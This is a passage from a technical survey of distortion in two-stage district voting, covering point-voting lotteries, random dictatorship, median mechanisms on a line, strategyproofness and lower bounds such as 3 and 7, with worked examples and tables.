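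Plurality also does better in small districts than the km² bound suggests, because at least one voter ranks the winner first and so values it at 1/m or more. For a single election in which voters' values depend linearly on d features of the candidates, *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives plurality's distortion as order min(n, m)·d. Unit-sum values are the special case where d = m, so with fewer voters than candidates, plurality's distortion is of order nm instead of m².

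In small districts, even a dictatorship does about as well in the worst case as any other deterministic mechanism on rankings. Suppose there are 100 candidates and ten districts of 20 voters each. The km² formula would give 100,000, but First-of-First has a distortion of at most 20,000. We can repeat the replacement argument with all 20 voters in each district having different favourites. The winner may then be worth only 0.01 to a single voter and nothing to anyone else, while x has a welfare of about 90. Every deterministic mechanism on rankings therefore has a distortion of at least about 9,000 here, so giving up strategyproofness could reduce the worst-case distortion by little more than half.

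## Lotteries in both stages: truthful mechanisms that districts do not harm

If neither stage uses chance, a strategyproof district vote with three or more candidates and finite distortion always has a dictator. Lotteries remove this restriction, but they help much more when both stages use them. With lotteries in both stages, some mechanisms give every candidate the same chance of winning in a district vote as in a single vote, so dividing voters into districts does not reduce welfare or give anyone a new reason to lie.

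### Chance in the second stage only

Suppose each district picks its representative without chance, and the second stage draws one of the k representatives, each with probability 1/k. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris prove that if the district rule has a distortion of δ in a single vote, this mechanism has a distortion of at most kδ. Write SW_d(c) for the total value that the voters of district d place on candidate c, a_d for the district's representative and o for the best candidate overall. Then

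expected welfare = (1/k) Σ_d SW(a_d) ≥ (1/k) Σ_d SW_d(a_d) ≥ (1/k) Σ_d SW_d(o)/δ = SW(o)/(kδ).

The first inequality leaves out any value a representative has outside their own district. The second holds because o is worth at most δ times as much to a district as its own representative. The argument does not depend on the sizes of the districts, so they may be unequal.

With honest scores inside the districts, δ is 1 and the distortion is at most k, compared with order km when plurality chooses among the representatives. In the earlier worst case with ten districts of 100 voters and 20 candidates, plurality elected the representative of a nearly indifferent district, and the best candidate had 101 times as much welfare. A random draw elects that representative with probability 1/10, which lowers the ratio to about 5.3.

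No mechanism with a unanimous first stage can guarantee a distortion below k if there are more candidates than districts. Suppose each district has a different favourite, to whom all its voters give just over half their value, and voters in every district give just under half to another candidate, x. Each district must send its favourite, who is worth about λ/2 in total, while x is worth about kλ/2. All the representatives are equally good, so how the second stage chooses among them makes no difference. For the same reason, the lower bound of order √k for deterministic district rules that need not be unanimous still applies when the second stage is a lottery.

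If the districts use only rankings, a random draw in the second stage may not help at all. Plurality in the districts followed by a random draw has a distortion of order km², no better than plurality in both stages. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris argue that every deterministic district rule that uses only rankings and breaks ties by a fixed order of the candidates has this problem. In their construction, all voters rank the same candidate x first or second, and m/2 candidates tie for first place in each district. The fixed order selects a different candidate in each district, so the k representatives are all different, and each is ranked first by only 2λ/m voters in their own district. Those voters are nearly indifferent between the candidates, while everyone else splits their value between their favourite and x.

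The published proof has a gap because its indifferent voters value all the candidates equally. Every representative then gets some value from every district, which reduces the ratio to order m². The proof works if these voters rank the other districts' representatives last and give them no value, as long as there are at least about twice as many candidates as districts. With ten districts of 100 voters and 50 candidates, the ratio is 4,930 with this change and 601 without it.

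Requiring strategyproofness makes distortion worse. A strategyproof mechanism that works for any number of districts needs a strategyproof district rule, so with three or more candidates a deterministic first stage makes one voter in each district a dictator. Drawing one of the k dictators at random still gives the other voters no influence. Suppose 1,000 voters form ten districts and there are 50 candidates. Each dictator has a different favourite and splits their value almost equally between that favourite and the 40 candidates who are no dictator's favourite. If the other 990 voters value only one of those 40, that candidate has 40,600 times the welfare of any representative. The draw hardly helps, since the worst ratio with a single fixed dictator is 49,951.

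### Passing a point-voting scheme through the districts

Much lower distortion is possible if the districts use chance too. Take any point-voting scheme, which draws a voter at random and elects their t-th choice with a fixed probability pₜ. Let n_d be the number of voters in district d. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris turn the scheme into a two-stage mechanism:

1. Each district draws one of its own voters at random and sends that voter's t-th choice with probability pₜ.
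2. The second stage draws one district, with probability n_d/n for district d, and elects its representative.

A voter in district d decides the election if their district draws them, which has a probability of 1/n_d, and the second stage draws their district, which has a probability of n_d/n. The product is 1/n for every voter, whatever the size of their district. Write rᵢ(a) for the position of candidate a in voter i's ranking. Then

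Pr[a wins] = Σ_d (n_d/n) · (1/n_d) · Σ_{i in d} p_{rᵢ(a)} = (1/n) Σᵢ p_{rᵢ(a)},

which is a's chance of winning when the scheme runs as a single vote.

The mechanism is therefore strategyproof and has the same distortion as a single vote. Under unit-sum values, the harmonic rule has distortion of order √(m log m), compared with order nm for a deterministic strategyproof mechanism. No strategyproof mechanism that uses only rankings can achieve a lower order, because the lower bound for single votes also applies to two-stage votes. The probabilities are equal however voters' values are normalized, so the best strategyproof lottery for values from 0 to 1 also keeps its distortion, of order m^(2/3), when voters are divided into districts.

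Districts do no harm here because a point-voting scheme uses only one voter's ranking. A district can pass on the candidate drawn from that ranking without losing any information the scheme would have used. Districts can't do the same for an overall majority vote, which depends on the total count.

The harmonic rule avoids the lower bound of k because it isn't unanimous. In the election behind that bound, with 100 districts and 101 candidates, a unanimous first stage gives x, everyone's second choice, no chance of winning, and the loss is a factor of almost 100. The harmonic rule elects x with a probability of about 5%. Since x has 100 times the welfare of any other candidate, this reduces the factor to about 16.

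The probabilities also stay the same however anyone draws the district boundaries, unlike the winner under plurality or range voting.

### Two unequal districts

With three candidates, the harmonic rule elects the drawn voter's first, second and third choices with probabilities 29/66, 20/66 and 17/66. In one example, the first district has three voters. Two rank the candidates a, b, c and one ranks them b, a, c. The only voter in the second district ranks them c, b, a.

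In the first district, a becomes the representative with probability (29 + 29 + 20)/(3 × 66) = 26/66, b with probability 23/66 and c with probability 17/66. In the second district, the probabilities for a, b and c are 17/66, 20/66 and 29/66. The second stage draws the first district with probability 3/4, so a wins with probability (3 × 26 + 17)/(4 × 66) = 23.75/66, or 36.0%. A single vote over all four ballots gives a the same probability, (29 + 29 + 20 + 17)/(4 × 66).

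| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First district's representative | 39.4% | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| Second district's representative | 25.8% | 30.3% | 43.9% |
| Winner, districts drawn in proportion to size | 36.0% | 33.7% | 30.3% |
| Winner in a single vote | 36.0% | 33.7% | 30.3% |
| Winner, districts drawn with equal probability | 32.6% | 32.6% | 34.8% |

If the second stage instead draws each district with probability 1/2, c becomes the most likely winner, although three of the four voters rank c last. The lone voter in the second district now decides the election with probability 1/2, and each of the other three with probability 1/6. Every voter still does best by voting truthfully, because these probabilities don't depend on the ballots, but the result now depends on the sizes of the districts.

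Under an equal draw, each voter in the largest district, with n* members, decides the election with probability 1/(kn*) instead of 1/n, and no voter has a smaller chance. With normalized values, expected welfare can therefore fall by a factor of at most kn*/n, which is 1.5 in this example and never more than k.

### Spatial preferences

Gkatzelis and colleagues point out that the harmonic rule has unbounded metric distortion, because it gives every candidate some chance of winning, even one whom all voters rank last and who may be arbitrarily far away. Random dictatorship has a metric distortion just below 3, but its unit-sum distortion is of order m^(3/2).

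The Truncated Harmonic rule, a lottery found by Gkatzelis and colleagues, does well in both models. It finds the Plurality Veto winner, draws a random voter, and gives small harmonic probabilities to the candidates that voter prefers to the Plurality Veto winner, who gets the remaining probability. For any fixed ε above 0, this rule can have a metric distortion of 3 + ε and a unit-sum distortion of at most order √m · log m. But it isn't strategyproof. With three or more candidates, every strategyproof lottery on rankings with finite metric distortion is a mixture of dictatorships, and no such mixture has a lower order of unit-sum distortion than random dictatorship. Anyone who wants a strategyproof lottery therefore has to choose between the two models of preferences.

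Random dictatorship is a point-voting scheme, so it is also unchanged by districts. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris suggested applying their construction to spatial preferences, and Abam, Kareshki and colleagues (2025) were the first to study lotteries in that setting, in *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting*. Their mechanism uses random dictatorship in each district and then picks one of the district representatives uniformly at random. If the districts are equal in size, each of the n voters is dictator with probability 1/n and the distortion is at most 3 − 2/n, as in a single vote. No deterministic two-stage mechanism can guarantee a distortion below 7.

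Using a lottery only in the second stage achieves a distortion of 5 − 2/k for equal districts. Each district can use a deterministic rule with a distortion of 3, and the lottery adds at most 2 − 2/k. Abam and colleagues prove that no deterministic district rule does better, using districts of two voters who disagree about which of two candidates is best. The rule has to break each of these ties, so with 2k candidates, at least one candidate, z, loses to k or more of the others. Suppose z is at the centre of a star and k of the candidates who beat z are at the ends of its arms, 2 units away. Each district has its own arm, with one voter at z and the other halfway along the arm, so it chooses the candidate at the end of that arm as its representative. The voters' total distance is k to z and 5k − 2 to any representative, which gives a ratio of 5 − 2/k.

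If both stages may use chance, no mechanism can guarantee distortion below 3 − 2/n. The proof puts one voter in each district. A mechanism with finite distortion must then choose that voter's favourite as the district's representative. In the star election from the discussion of single votes, everyone ranks the central candidate z second, so z represents no district. Every possible winner's total distance from the voters is therefore 3 − 2/n times that of z.

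Random dictatorship matches this lower bound, so requiring truthfulness doesn't raise the best distortion guarantee for equal districts, although it does in a single vote, from at most 2.125 to 3 − 2/n. Single-vote lotteries achieve distortion below 3 by electing candidates who are many voters' second choice, such as z. The districts in this election never send z to the second stage, so ignoring second choices doesn't worsen a truthful mechanism's guarantee.

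However, this comparison is between guarantees that must hold for every equal division of the voters, including one voter per district. With a single district, the mechanism is an ordinary vote, and assuming honest voters does allow a lower distortion. The argument extends to districts of any fixed size λ. When all voters in a district share a favourite, the district must send that candidate with certainty. Otherwise, if every district were a copy of this one and all voters stood at their favourite, there would be some chance that no district sent the favourite, and the distortion would be infinite. If all λ voters of each district stand at the same point on the district's arm, the total distance is kλ to z and (3k − 2)λ to any representative, so the distortion is at least 3 − 2/k. With 50 districts of 20 voters, relying on honest voters could reduce the guarantee from 2.998 to 2.96 at best.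 Requiring truthfulness can raise the distortion by more than that only if there are few districts or few candidates, since the star needs k + 1 candidates.

The result also requires the winner to be one of the representatives, as in the model used by Abam and colleagues. In that model, the second stage may use the district sizes and the representatives' rankings of one another. If it could also use their rankings of all candidates and elect any candidate, it could elect z, whom every representative in the star ranks second. The star also does not fit into Euclidean space once it has many arms. For Euclidean distances, Abam and colleagues prove lower bounds of only about √5 ≈ 2.24 when both stages can use lotteries and 2 + √5 ≈ 4.24 when only the second stage can. Requiring truthfulness could therefore still increase the best achievable distortion in Euclidean space.

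Finally, the districts have to be equal in size. Abam and colleagues average the distances within each district and then average the results across districts, which matches total distance only when districts are equal. When they are unequal, drawing each district with equal probability has a distortion of at most 3 − 2/(kn*) by their measure, but it can do very badly on total distance. Suppose one district has a single voter and the other has 999, so the lone voter decides the outcome half the time. If that voter stands halfway between x and y and votes for x, and everyone else is at y, the expected total distance is 1,000 times the minimum. Drawing the districts in proportion to size restores the guarantee of 2.998. With normalized values, the same mistake loses at most a factor of 2, because the loss depends on how little influence the other voters keep, rather than on how much one badly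 placed voter gains, as it does with distances.

Abam and colleagues also study measures that count only the worst-off voter or the worst-off district:

| Cost within each district | Cost across districts | Best distortion, chance in second stage only | Best distortion, chance in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 5 − 2/k | 3 − 2/n (equal districts) |
| Average | Maximum | 5 | 3 |
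| Maximum | Average | 3 | between 3 − 2/n and 3 |
| Maximum | Maximum | 3 | 3 |

When the cost within a district is the distance of its farthest voter, randomizing the first stage barely helps, as is also true in a single vote. Suppose n voters each have a different favourite among n candidates, and their rankings all follow the same cycle. Some candidate c wins with probability at most 1/n. If c is at 0, the voter who ranks c first is at −0.5, the other voters are at 0.5 and the other candidates are at 1, then the farthest voter is 0.5 away from c and 1.5 away from any other candidate. The distortion is therefore at least 3 − 2/n, which is only 2/n below the 3 that deterministic rules guarantee.

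### Joke ratings

Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris tested many of these mechanisms on ratings of eight jokes from the Jester dataset, using much the same method as the earlier simulations of plurality. In each of 1,000 runs, they sampled 100 users, rescaled each user's ratings to sum to 1 and divided the users at random into equal districts, from 1 to 25 of them. Plurality chose among the representatives when the district rule was deterministic, and an equal draw did so when it was a lottery. The table gives the average distortion:

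| District rule | 1 district | 5 districts | 25 districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 1 | 1.018 | 1.022 |
| Borda count | 1.007 | 1.020 | 1.031 |
| Plurality | 1.049 | 1.064 | 1.067 |
| Veto (fewest last places) | 1.035 | 1.070 | 1.142 |
| Random dictatorship | 1.135 | 1.133 | 1.133 |
| Harmonic rule | 1.166 | 1.165 | 1.164 |

As the theory predicts, dividing the users made the deterministic rules perform worse but did not affect the lotteries. The small differences in the last two rows are sampling noise from estimating each lottery's welfare with 300 draws.

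But the lotteries were also worse than almost every deterministic rule, even with 25 districts. The Borda count, whose worst-case distortion is infinite, was the best rule that used only rankings. The harmonic rule, which has nearly the best worst-case guarantee, did no better than drawing a random user and electing any joke except that user's least favourite. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris attribute this to the users' similar tastes. When most people agree on the good candidates, simple rules elect them, but a lottery sometimes elects another candidate.

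They found similar results with artificial data for 100 voters and eight candidates. In the most polarized of these electorates, where most values before rescaling were close to either 0 or 1, plurality's average distortion rose from 1.086 in a single vote to 1.124 with 25 districts, while random dictatorship's stayed between 1.140 and 1.148.

These experiments don't test the main advantage of the lotteries, because all the voters are honest. The deterministic rules in the table are all open to manipulation, and nobody measured how they perform when voters manipulate them. The deterministic strategyproof alternative is a dictatorship. Since the users were in random order, making the first user dictator would give the same average welfare as random dictatorship. The lottery is better only when the dictator is badly placed, and averages over random samples don't show such cases.

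### Can a lottery be acceptable?

A lottery with a good guarantee on expected distance can still elect a very bad candidate. Suppose 99% of voters stand at x and 1% at y. Random dictatorship elects y with probability 1%, and the voters' total distance to y is 99 times their total distance to x. The expected total is only 1.98 times the minimum because y is so unlikely to be elected.

Squared distortion is one measure of this risk. It is the expected value of the squared ratio of the winner's cost to the best candidate's. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) uses elections of this type to show that random dictatorship has unbounded squared distortion. If a share f of the voters are at y, the squared distortion is (1 − f)/f, which is 99 in the example and grows without limit as f approaches 0.

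Fain, Goel and colleagues (2018) prove in *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* that squared distortion grows at least in proportion to m for any mechanism that uses only a fixed number of each voter's top choices. Their mechanism, Random Referee, draws three voters. The first two name their favourites, and the third chooses between them. In the example, y now wins only if at least two of the three voters come from the 1%, which happens with probability about 0.03%. In any election, Random Referee has a squared distortion of at most 21 and an ordinary distortion of at most 4.583.

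Fain and colleagues don't claim that Random Referee is truthful, and with three or more candidates it can't be, because it isn't a mixture of dictatorships. A voter whose favourite would never be chosen by the referee may do better by naming a compromise candidate. Every truthful lottery that takes rankings as input and has finite metric distortion uses only first choices, so its squared distortion grows at least in proportion to m. Such a lottery can therefore have low distortion, but not a low risk of very bad outcomes.

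Seddighin and Seddighin raise a related objection, that a lottery may give some chance to candidates whom most voters find unacceptable. One response is to draw the winner from a short list. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an equal draw from a list of constant length can have a distortion below 3, and Seddighin and Seddighin report a later proof that 164 places are enough. A short list does not keep distortion low for truthful rules. If there are more than s candidates, a mixture of dictatorships that never gives more than s of them a chance can have at most s possible dictators. One of these dictators must have a probability of at least 1/s, so the distortion is at least 1 + 2(n − 1)/s, which is about 13 with 1,000 voters and 164 places.

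Defenders of lotteries can reply that a guarantee in expectation also limits how often very bad outcomes occur. Under random dictatorship, the winner's total distance is never less than the minimum and averages less than three times the minimum, so the chance that it is at least 21 times the minimum is below 10%. This defence is weaker for the harmonic rule. With many candidates, the rule usually fails to elect even a candidate who is everybody's favourite, so its expected welfare can come almost entirely from an unlikely outcome.

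How convincing the reply is also depends on whether the numbers are utilities or distances. If a voter's utilities represent her choices between lotteries, they already reflect her attitude to risk. A voter who dreads a candidate gives that candidate a low utility, and subtracting more for risk would count her dread twice. Distances don't reflect attitudes to risk, and a voter might well prefer a guaranteed distance of 2 to an even chance of 0 or 4. The objection is therefore stronger in the spatial model, where random dictatorship also has its best guarantee.

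An expected value means more when a group votes often and good and bad draws can even out. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) observes that the internet lets people vote far more often than paper ballots do. It also quotes Richard Zeckhauser, who argued in 1969 that refusing to consider lotteries can produce results many people find unfair and perhaps inefficient. But it mainly defends maximal lotteries, which involve chance only when majorities form a cycle, and evidence from political elections suggests that such cycles are uncommon. Random dictatorship involves chance in almost every election, so this defence doesn't extend to it.

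Voters also have to trust the draw. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) gives the example of a chair telling a voter that her candidate lost because someone else was randomly chosen as dictator, a claim she can hardly check. If each district holds its own draw, voters have more draws to trust. Drawing the district first leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and then only that district needs to draw a voter. The same paper proposes replacing the draw with a game in which voters submit whole numbers along with their votes, and modular arithmetic uses these numbers to select the dictator. If at least two voters pick their numbers at random and everyone votes honestly, nobody can gain by acting differently. This makes honest voting part of an equilibrium, but the game is not strategyproof, because a voter who could predict the other numbers could make herself dictator.

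## Districts on a line with fixed candidates: from 3 to 7

With unrestricted preferences and three or more candidates, the only deterministic strategyproof district votes with finite distortion are dictatorships. Spatial preferences allow much better mechanisms if the candidates are on a line. The best strategyproof mechanism for equal districts then has a distortion of 7, compared with 3 for a single vote.

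### Majorities of majorities

Suppose there are only two candidates. Each district holds a majority vote, and the candidate who carries more districts wins. This mechanism is strategyproof, but it can elect a candidate whom only four of nine voters support.

Let w be the winner, o the better candidate and D the distance between them. The loss depends on f, the share of all voters who prefer w to o.

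- A voter who prefers w is no further from w than from o, and is at least D/2 away from o.
- Any other voter can reach w by way of o, so w costs that voter at most D more than o does.

Adding up gives SC(w) ≤ SC(o) + (1 − f)nD, and the first group alone makes SC(o) at least fnD/2. Therefore

SC(w)/SC(o) ≤ 1 + 2(1 − f)/f = 2/f − 1.

The ratio reaches this bound when the winner's supporters stand halfway between the candidates and everyone else stands at o.

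In a single majority vote, f is at least 1/2 and the distortion is at most 3. With three districts of three voters, f can be as low as 4/9 and the distortion as high as 3.5. With 101 districts of 101 voters, a candidate can win with 51 votes in each of 51 districts, or 2,601 of 10,201 in total, which allows a distortion of 6.84. As the districts become larger and more numerous, the minimum f approaches 1/4 and the maximum distortion approaches 7.

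Each further level of voting roughly halves the support a winner needs. With L levels of bare majorities, f approaches 1/2^L and the distortion approaches 2^(L+1) − 1, which is 15 for three levels and 31 for four. Even with groups of three, after seven levels 128 of the 2,187 voters can determine the winner, and the distortion is about 33.

These worst cases occur only when some of the winner's supporters barely prefer the winner. Anshelevich and Postl's condition of decisiveness rules such voters out by requiring that each voter's favourite be at most some factor θ times as far away as the other candidate. The same calculation gives a bound of 3 + 4θ for two levels and 1 + 2θ for a single vote. If every voter stands at their favourite's position, θ is 0 and a single majority vote always elects the better candidate. With districts, the winner's total distance from the voters can still be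 almost 3 times the better candidate's, because the winner may have only a quarter of the voters.

### Two median mechanisms

For any number of candidates on a line, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris compared two mechanisms for equal districts. Both elect the median representative, or the left one of the two in the middle if the number of districts is even. They differ in how each district chooses its representative:

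- Under MinimizeMedian, the district sends the candidate with the lowest total distance to its voters.
- Under DistributedMedian, it sends the favourite of its median voter.

MinimizeMedian needs the voters' exact positions, but DistributedMedian needs only their favourite candidates and the left-to-right order of the candidates. This is enough because the median voter's favourite is also the median of the voters' favourites.

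MinimizeMedian has a distortion of 3, but voters can manipulate it, as in the earlier example of a voter at 0.4 who claims to be at 0. DistributedMedian removes the reason for such lies, but it can send a candidate who is farther in total from the district's voters. Suppose the candidates are at 0 and 1, and a district has voters at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9. MinimizeMedian sends the candidate at 1, unless one of the voters at 0.45 claims to be at 0. DistributedMedian sends the candidate at 0 even if everyone is honest, although that candidate's total distance from the voters is 1.5 times the other's.

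DistributedMedian is strategyproof because a voter can only move the winner away from her favourite. If her district's representative is to the right of her favourite, she is to the left of the district's median voter. She can change the representative only by reporting a position to the right of the median, which moves the representative further right. If the representative is already her favourite, any change is a move away from her favourite.

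Suppose such a lie moves the representative to the right. The median of all the representatives then either stays where it is or also moves right. It can move only if the old representative was at or to the left of the old winner, so the old winner was already at or to the right of the voter's favourite. The new winner is further right and therefore worse for her. The same argument with left and right swapped covers moves to the left.

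An order-statistic mechanism takes the q-th voter from the left in each district and then the p-th representative from the left. Every such mechanism is strategyproof, for the same reason as the one that takes the middle voter and the middle representative.

Counting supporters also shows why DistributedMedian has a distortion of at most 7. Suppose the winner w is to the left of the best candidate o. At least half the districts have representatives at w or further left. In each of these districts, at least half the voters have favourites at w or further left, and all of these voters prefer w to o. At least a quarter of all voters therefore prefer w, and setting f = 1/4 in the bound 2/f − 1 gives 7. With only two candidates, DistributedMedian is the majority of majorities, which shows that 7 is exact.

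### Combining two stages

The bound of 3 for MinimizeMedian follows from a theorem by Anshelevich and colleagues that holds in any space. If the district rule has distortion α in a single vote, and the second-stage rule has distortion β when the representatives are its voters, then the two-stage mechanism has distortion at most α + β + αβ.

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. Let y_d be the representative of district d, and let i be one of that district's λ voters. This voter can reach the winner w by way of y_d, so summing over all voters gives

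SC(w) ≤ Σᵢ d(i, y_d) + λ Σ_d d(y_d, w).

The first sum is at most α·SC(o), because no district's representative costs its voters more than α times what o does. In the second sum, replacing w with o loses a factor of at most β. A representative can in turn reach o by way of any voter in the district, so

λ Σ_d d(y_d, w) ≤ βλ Σ_d d(y_d, o) ≤ β Σᵢ [ d(i, y_d) + d(i, o) ] ≤ β(α + 1)·SC(o).

Together the two parts give α + β + αβ.

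On a line, the median representative has the lowest total distance to the representatives, so β = 1. MinimizeMedian also makes the best choice within each district, so α = 1 and the total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Choosing the median voter's favourite has a distortion of 3 in a single vote, so DistributedMedian has α = 3 and the total is again 3 + 1 + 3 = 7.

The formula equals (1 + α)(1 + β) − 1, so each additional level multiplies the loss. Even if every level chooses optimally from what it receives, the bound is 3 for two levels and 7 for three.

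A factor of 3 is unavoidable with two stages, even if all voters honestly report their exact positions. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris prove this using districts in which all voters stand at the same point. Let a stand at 0 and b at 1, and suppose that a wins when two districts send different candidates. If a district at 1/2 sent a, then a would win when the other district is at 1, despite having three times b's total distance. To keep the factor below 3, the district at 1/2 must therefore send b. Now suppose there are many districts, with slightly more than half at 1/2 and the rest at 0. A further argument shows that b must win, although its total distance is almost three times that of a. This happens because the second stage treats a nearly indifferent district the same as one whose voters all stand at their favourite candidate.

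### Why no strategyproof mechanism beats 7

A mechanism that uses voters' exact positions can achieve a distortion of 3, but a strategyproof mechanism can't use them. As the copying argument showed, strategyproofness requires that no voter can improve her own district's representative by lying. Suppose a voter moves without changing her ranking of the candidates, and her district's representative changes from x to y. She prefers the same one of the two at both positions, so at one position she would gain by claiming to be at the other. Apart from ties, the representative therefore depends only on the voters' rankings.

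With two candidates, a winner preferred by a share f of the voters can have a total distance up to 2/f − 1 times the other candidate's. A mechanism with a distortion below 7 must therefore never elect a candidate supported by a quarter of the voters or less. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris show that no mechanism can keep the winner's support well above a quarter in every election. Suppose again that a wins when two districts send different candidates; otherwise we can swap the names. A district whose voters all prefer the same candidate must send that candidate, or the distortion would be infinite.

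1. Take a district in which three of four voters prefer a. It must send a, because otherwise b would win a one-district election with a quarter of the votes.
2. Combine this district with two others of four voters each, all of whom prefer b. Candidate a has three supporters among twelve voters, which is a quarter, so b must win. The second stage receives only the representatives' names, so b must win whenever two districts send b and one sends a.
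3. The same reasoning extends to larger elections. Suppose b must win with ℓ districts against ℓ − 1. Consider a district in which a share 1/2 + 1/(4ℓ) of the voters prefer a. If it sent b, then ℓ copies of it would beat ℓ − 1 districts that all support a, although b would have exactly a quarter of the voters. It must therefore send a. Now combine ℓ copies of it with ℓ + 1 districts that all support b. This time a has exactly a quarter of the voters, so b must win with ℓ + 1 districts against ℓ.
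4. Next, take an evenly split district. If it sent a, then a would win against a district that unanimously supports b, again with a quarter of the voters. Evenly split districts must therefore send b.
5. Finally, let 51 of 101 districts be evenly split and let the other 50 unanimously support a. The split districts send b, who wins by 51 districts to 50 with the support of only 25.2% of the voters. The distortion is 6.92, and it approaches 7 as the number of districts grows.

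Step 3 is needed because the second stage might not use a majority vote. For instance, it could elect a unless b carried two thirds of the districts. The argument shows that any such departure from majority already allows a distortion of 7.

The proof uses strategyproofness only to show that exact positions don't matter. A mechanism that receives only rankings can't use exact positions, so the same lower bound of 7 applies to it even if all voters are honest. DistributedMedian reaches that bound. On a line, requiring strategyproofness therefore doesn't increase the best achievable distortion if the ballots contain only rankings. Exact positions would lower it from 7 to 3 if voters reported them honestly, but voters may have reason to misreport them.

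### Unequal districts and a wider choice of winners

If the largest district has r times as many voters as the smallest, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris prove distortion bounds of 3r for MinimizeMedian and 7r for DistributedMedian. Counting supporters shows that at least a fraction 1/(2 + 2r) of voters support the winner, which improves the DistributedMedian bound to 4r + 3. For example, if three districts have 9, 9 and 81 voters, a candidate can win both small districts by 5 votes to 4 with only 10 supporters among the 99 voters, and the distortion is then 18.8.

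Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris asked whether a mechanism that uses district sizes could do better. Anshelevich and colleagues point out that weighting each representative by its district's size extends their results to total distance. DistributedMedian would then elect the weighted median of the representatives. The districts on the winner's side then contain at least half of all voters, and at least half of those voters prefer the winner to the best candidate. This restores the bound of 7. The mechanism remains strategyproof because voters' reports don't affect the weights.

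Allowing the second stage to elect a candidate who represents no district would not improve either guarantee on a line. The elections used to prove the lower bounds have only two candidates, and each represents at least one district. MinimizeMedian therefore remains the best possible mechanism when voters are honest, and DistributedMedian remains the best possible when they may not be.

### Protecting the worst-off

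Total distance can be low even if one voter or one district fares very badly. Anshelevich and colleagues also studied three measures that capture such cases, the same ones used in the comparison of lotteries: the distance of each district's farthest voter, averaged across districts; the highest average distance in any district; and the distance of the farthest voter overall.

Voudouris (2023), in *Tight Distortion Bounds for Distributed Single-Winner Metric Voting on a Line*, found the best ranking-based mechanisms for the first two of these measures. Both have a distortion of 2 + √5, or about 4.24, which matches an earlier lower bound. In the mechanism for the average distance of the farthest voters, each district sends the favourite of its rightmost voter, and the representative about 38% of the way from the left wins.

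To derive the 38%, let the winner w be the representative a fraction t of the way from the left, and let D again be the distance between w and the best candidate o.

- If o is to the left of w, the rightmost voter prefers w in a share of at least 1 − t of the districts. Each of these voters is at least D/2 from o, so the average for o is at least (1 − t)D/2. The average for w is at most D higher, which gives a ratio of at most 1 + 2/(1 − t).
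- If o is to the right of w, the rightmost voter prefers w in a share t of the districts, and so does everyone else there. Only the remaining districts can lose by the choice of w, each by at most D. The average for o is at least tD/2, so the ratio is at most 1 + 2(1 − t)/t.

Electing the median representative (t = 1/2) gives bounds of 5 and 3 in the two cases. Moving the winner's position left to t = (3 − √5)/2 makes both bounds equal to 2 + √5.

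To minimise the highest average distance in any district, Voudouris swaps the rules used in the two stages. Each district picks as its representative the favourite candidate of the voter about 38% of the way from the left, and the rightmost representative wins.

Both mechanisms are strategyproof, though Voudouris does not discuss this. Each selects the voter at a fixed place in the voters' order and then the representative at a fixed place in the representatives' order. They are therefore order-statistic mechanisms, and the argument for DistributedMedian applies to them.

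However, these mechanisms are poor choices for keeping total distance low, because protecting the farthest voter in each district gives that voter a great deal of power. Suppose each district has 100 voters. In about 62% of the districts, the rightmost voter stands halfway between o and a candidate w to the right of o, while all other voters stand at o. The first of Voudouris's mechanisms elects w, whose total distance is more than 300 times that of o.

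If voters honestly report their exact positions, the distortion can be as low as 1 + √2, or about 2.41, for the last two measures. In the mechanism Anshelevich and colleagues use to achieve this, a candidate is acceptable to a district if their cost to its voters is at most 2.41 times the lowest. Each district chooses its rightmost acceptable candidate as its representative, and the leftmost representative wins. Voters can gain by lying, however. Suppose the candidates are at 0 and 2 and the only voter is at 0.9. If she reports honestly, the candidate at 2 wins, being only about 1.2 times as far from her as the other. If she claims to be at 0, the candidate at 0 wins, whom she prefers.

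No strategyproof mechanism can match 2.41, because strategyproofness again limits it to rankings. The lower bounds for rankings therefore apply under every measure, and known strategyproof mechanisms reach all of them:

| Cost on a line, equal districts | Exact positions, honest voters | Rankings, honest voters | Strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of all voters | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Average distance of each district's farthest voter | 3 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
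| Highest average distance in any district | 2.41 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Distance of the farthest voter | 2.41 | 3 | 3 |

In the last row, even a dictatorship achieves the best possible guarantee for rankings.

### Spaces other than a line

The theorem on combining two stages also gives guarantees in general spaces. If the exact distances are known, both stages can make the best choice, and the distortion is at most 3. If only rankings are known, the districts can use Plurality Veto, which has a distortion of 3 in a single vote. The second stage can use a rule of Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, which has a distortion of 2 there because every representative is at distance 0 from their own favourite. The combined distortion is then at most 3 + 2 + 3 × 2 = 11.

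These figures assume that the second stage may elect any candidate. If it must elect a representative, even the best representative can have almost twice the best candidate's total distance from the representatives. The theorem then guarantees only a distortion of at most 5 with exact distances and 19 with rankings. On a line this restriction does no harm, because no candidate has a smaller total distance from the representatives than the median representative.

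The lower bound of 7 for rankings on a line also applies to general spaces, so the best distortion for average distance there lies between 7 and 11. Abam and colleagues improved the deterministic bounds for the other three measures but left this range unchanged. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026), which studies voting in several rounds, still cites only these two papers on spatial voting in districts.

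Abam and colleagues lowered the upper bound from 11 to 7 for the average distance of each district's farthest voter. The district rule hardly matters for this measure, as long as at least one voter in each district prefers the representative to the best candidate. That voter's distance to the best candidate is at most the farthest voter's, which limits how far away the representative can be. If the second-stage rule has a distortion of β, the overall distortion is at most 2β + 3, and β = 2 gives 7.

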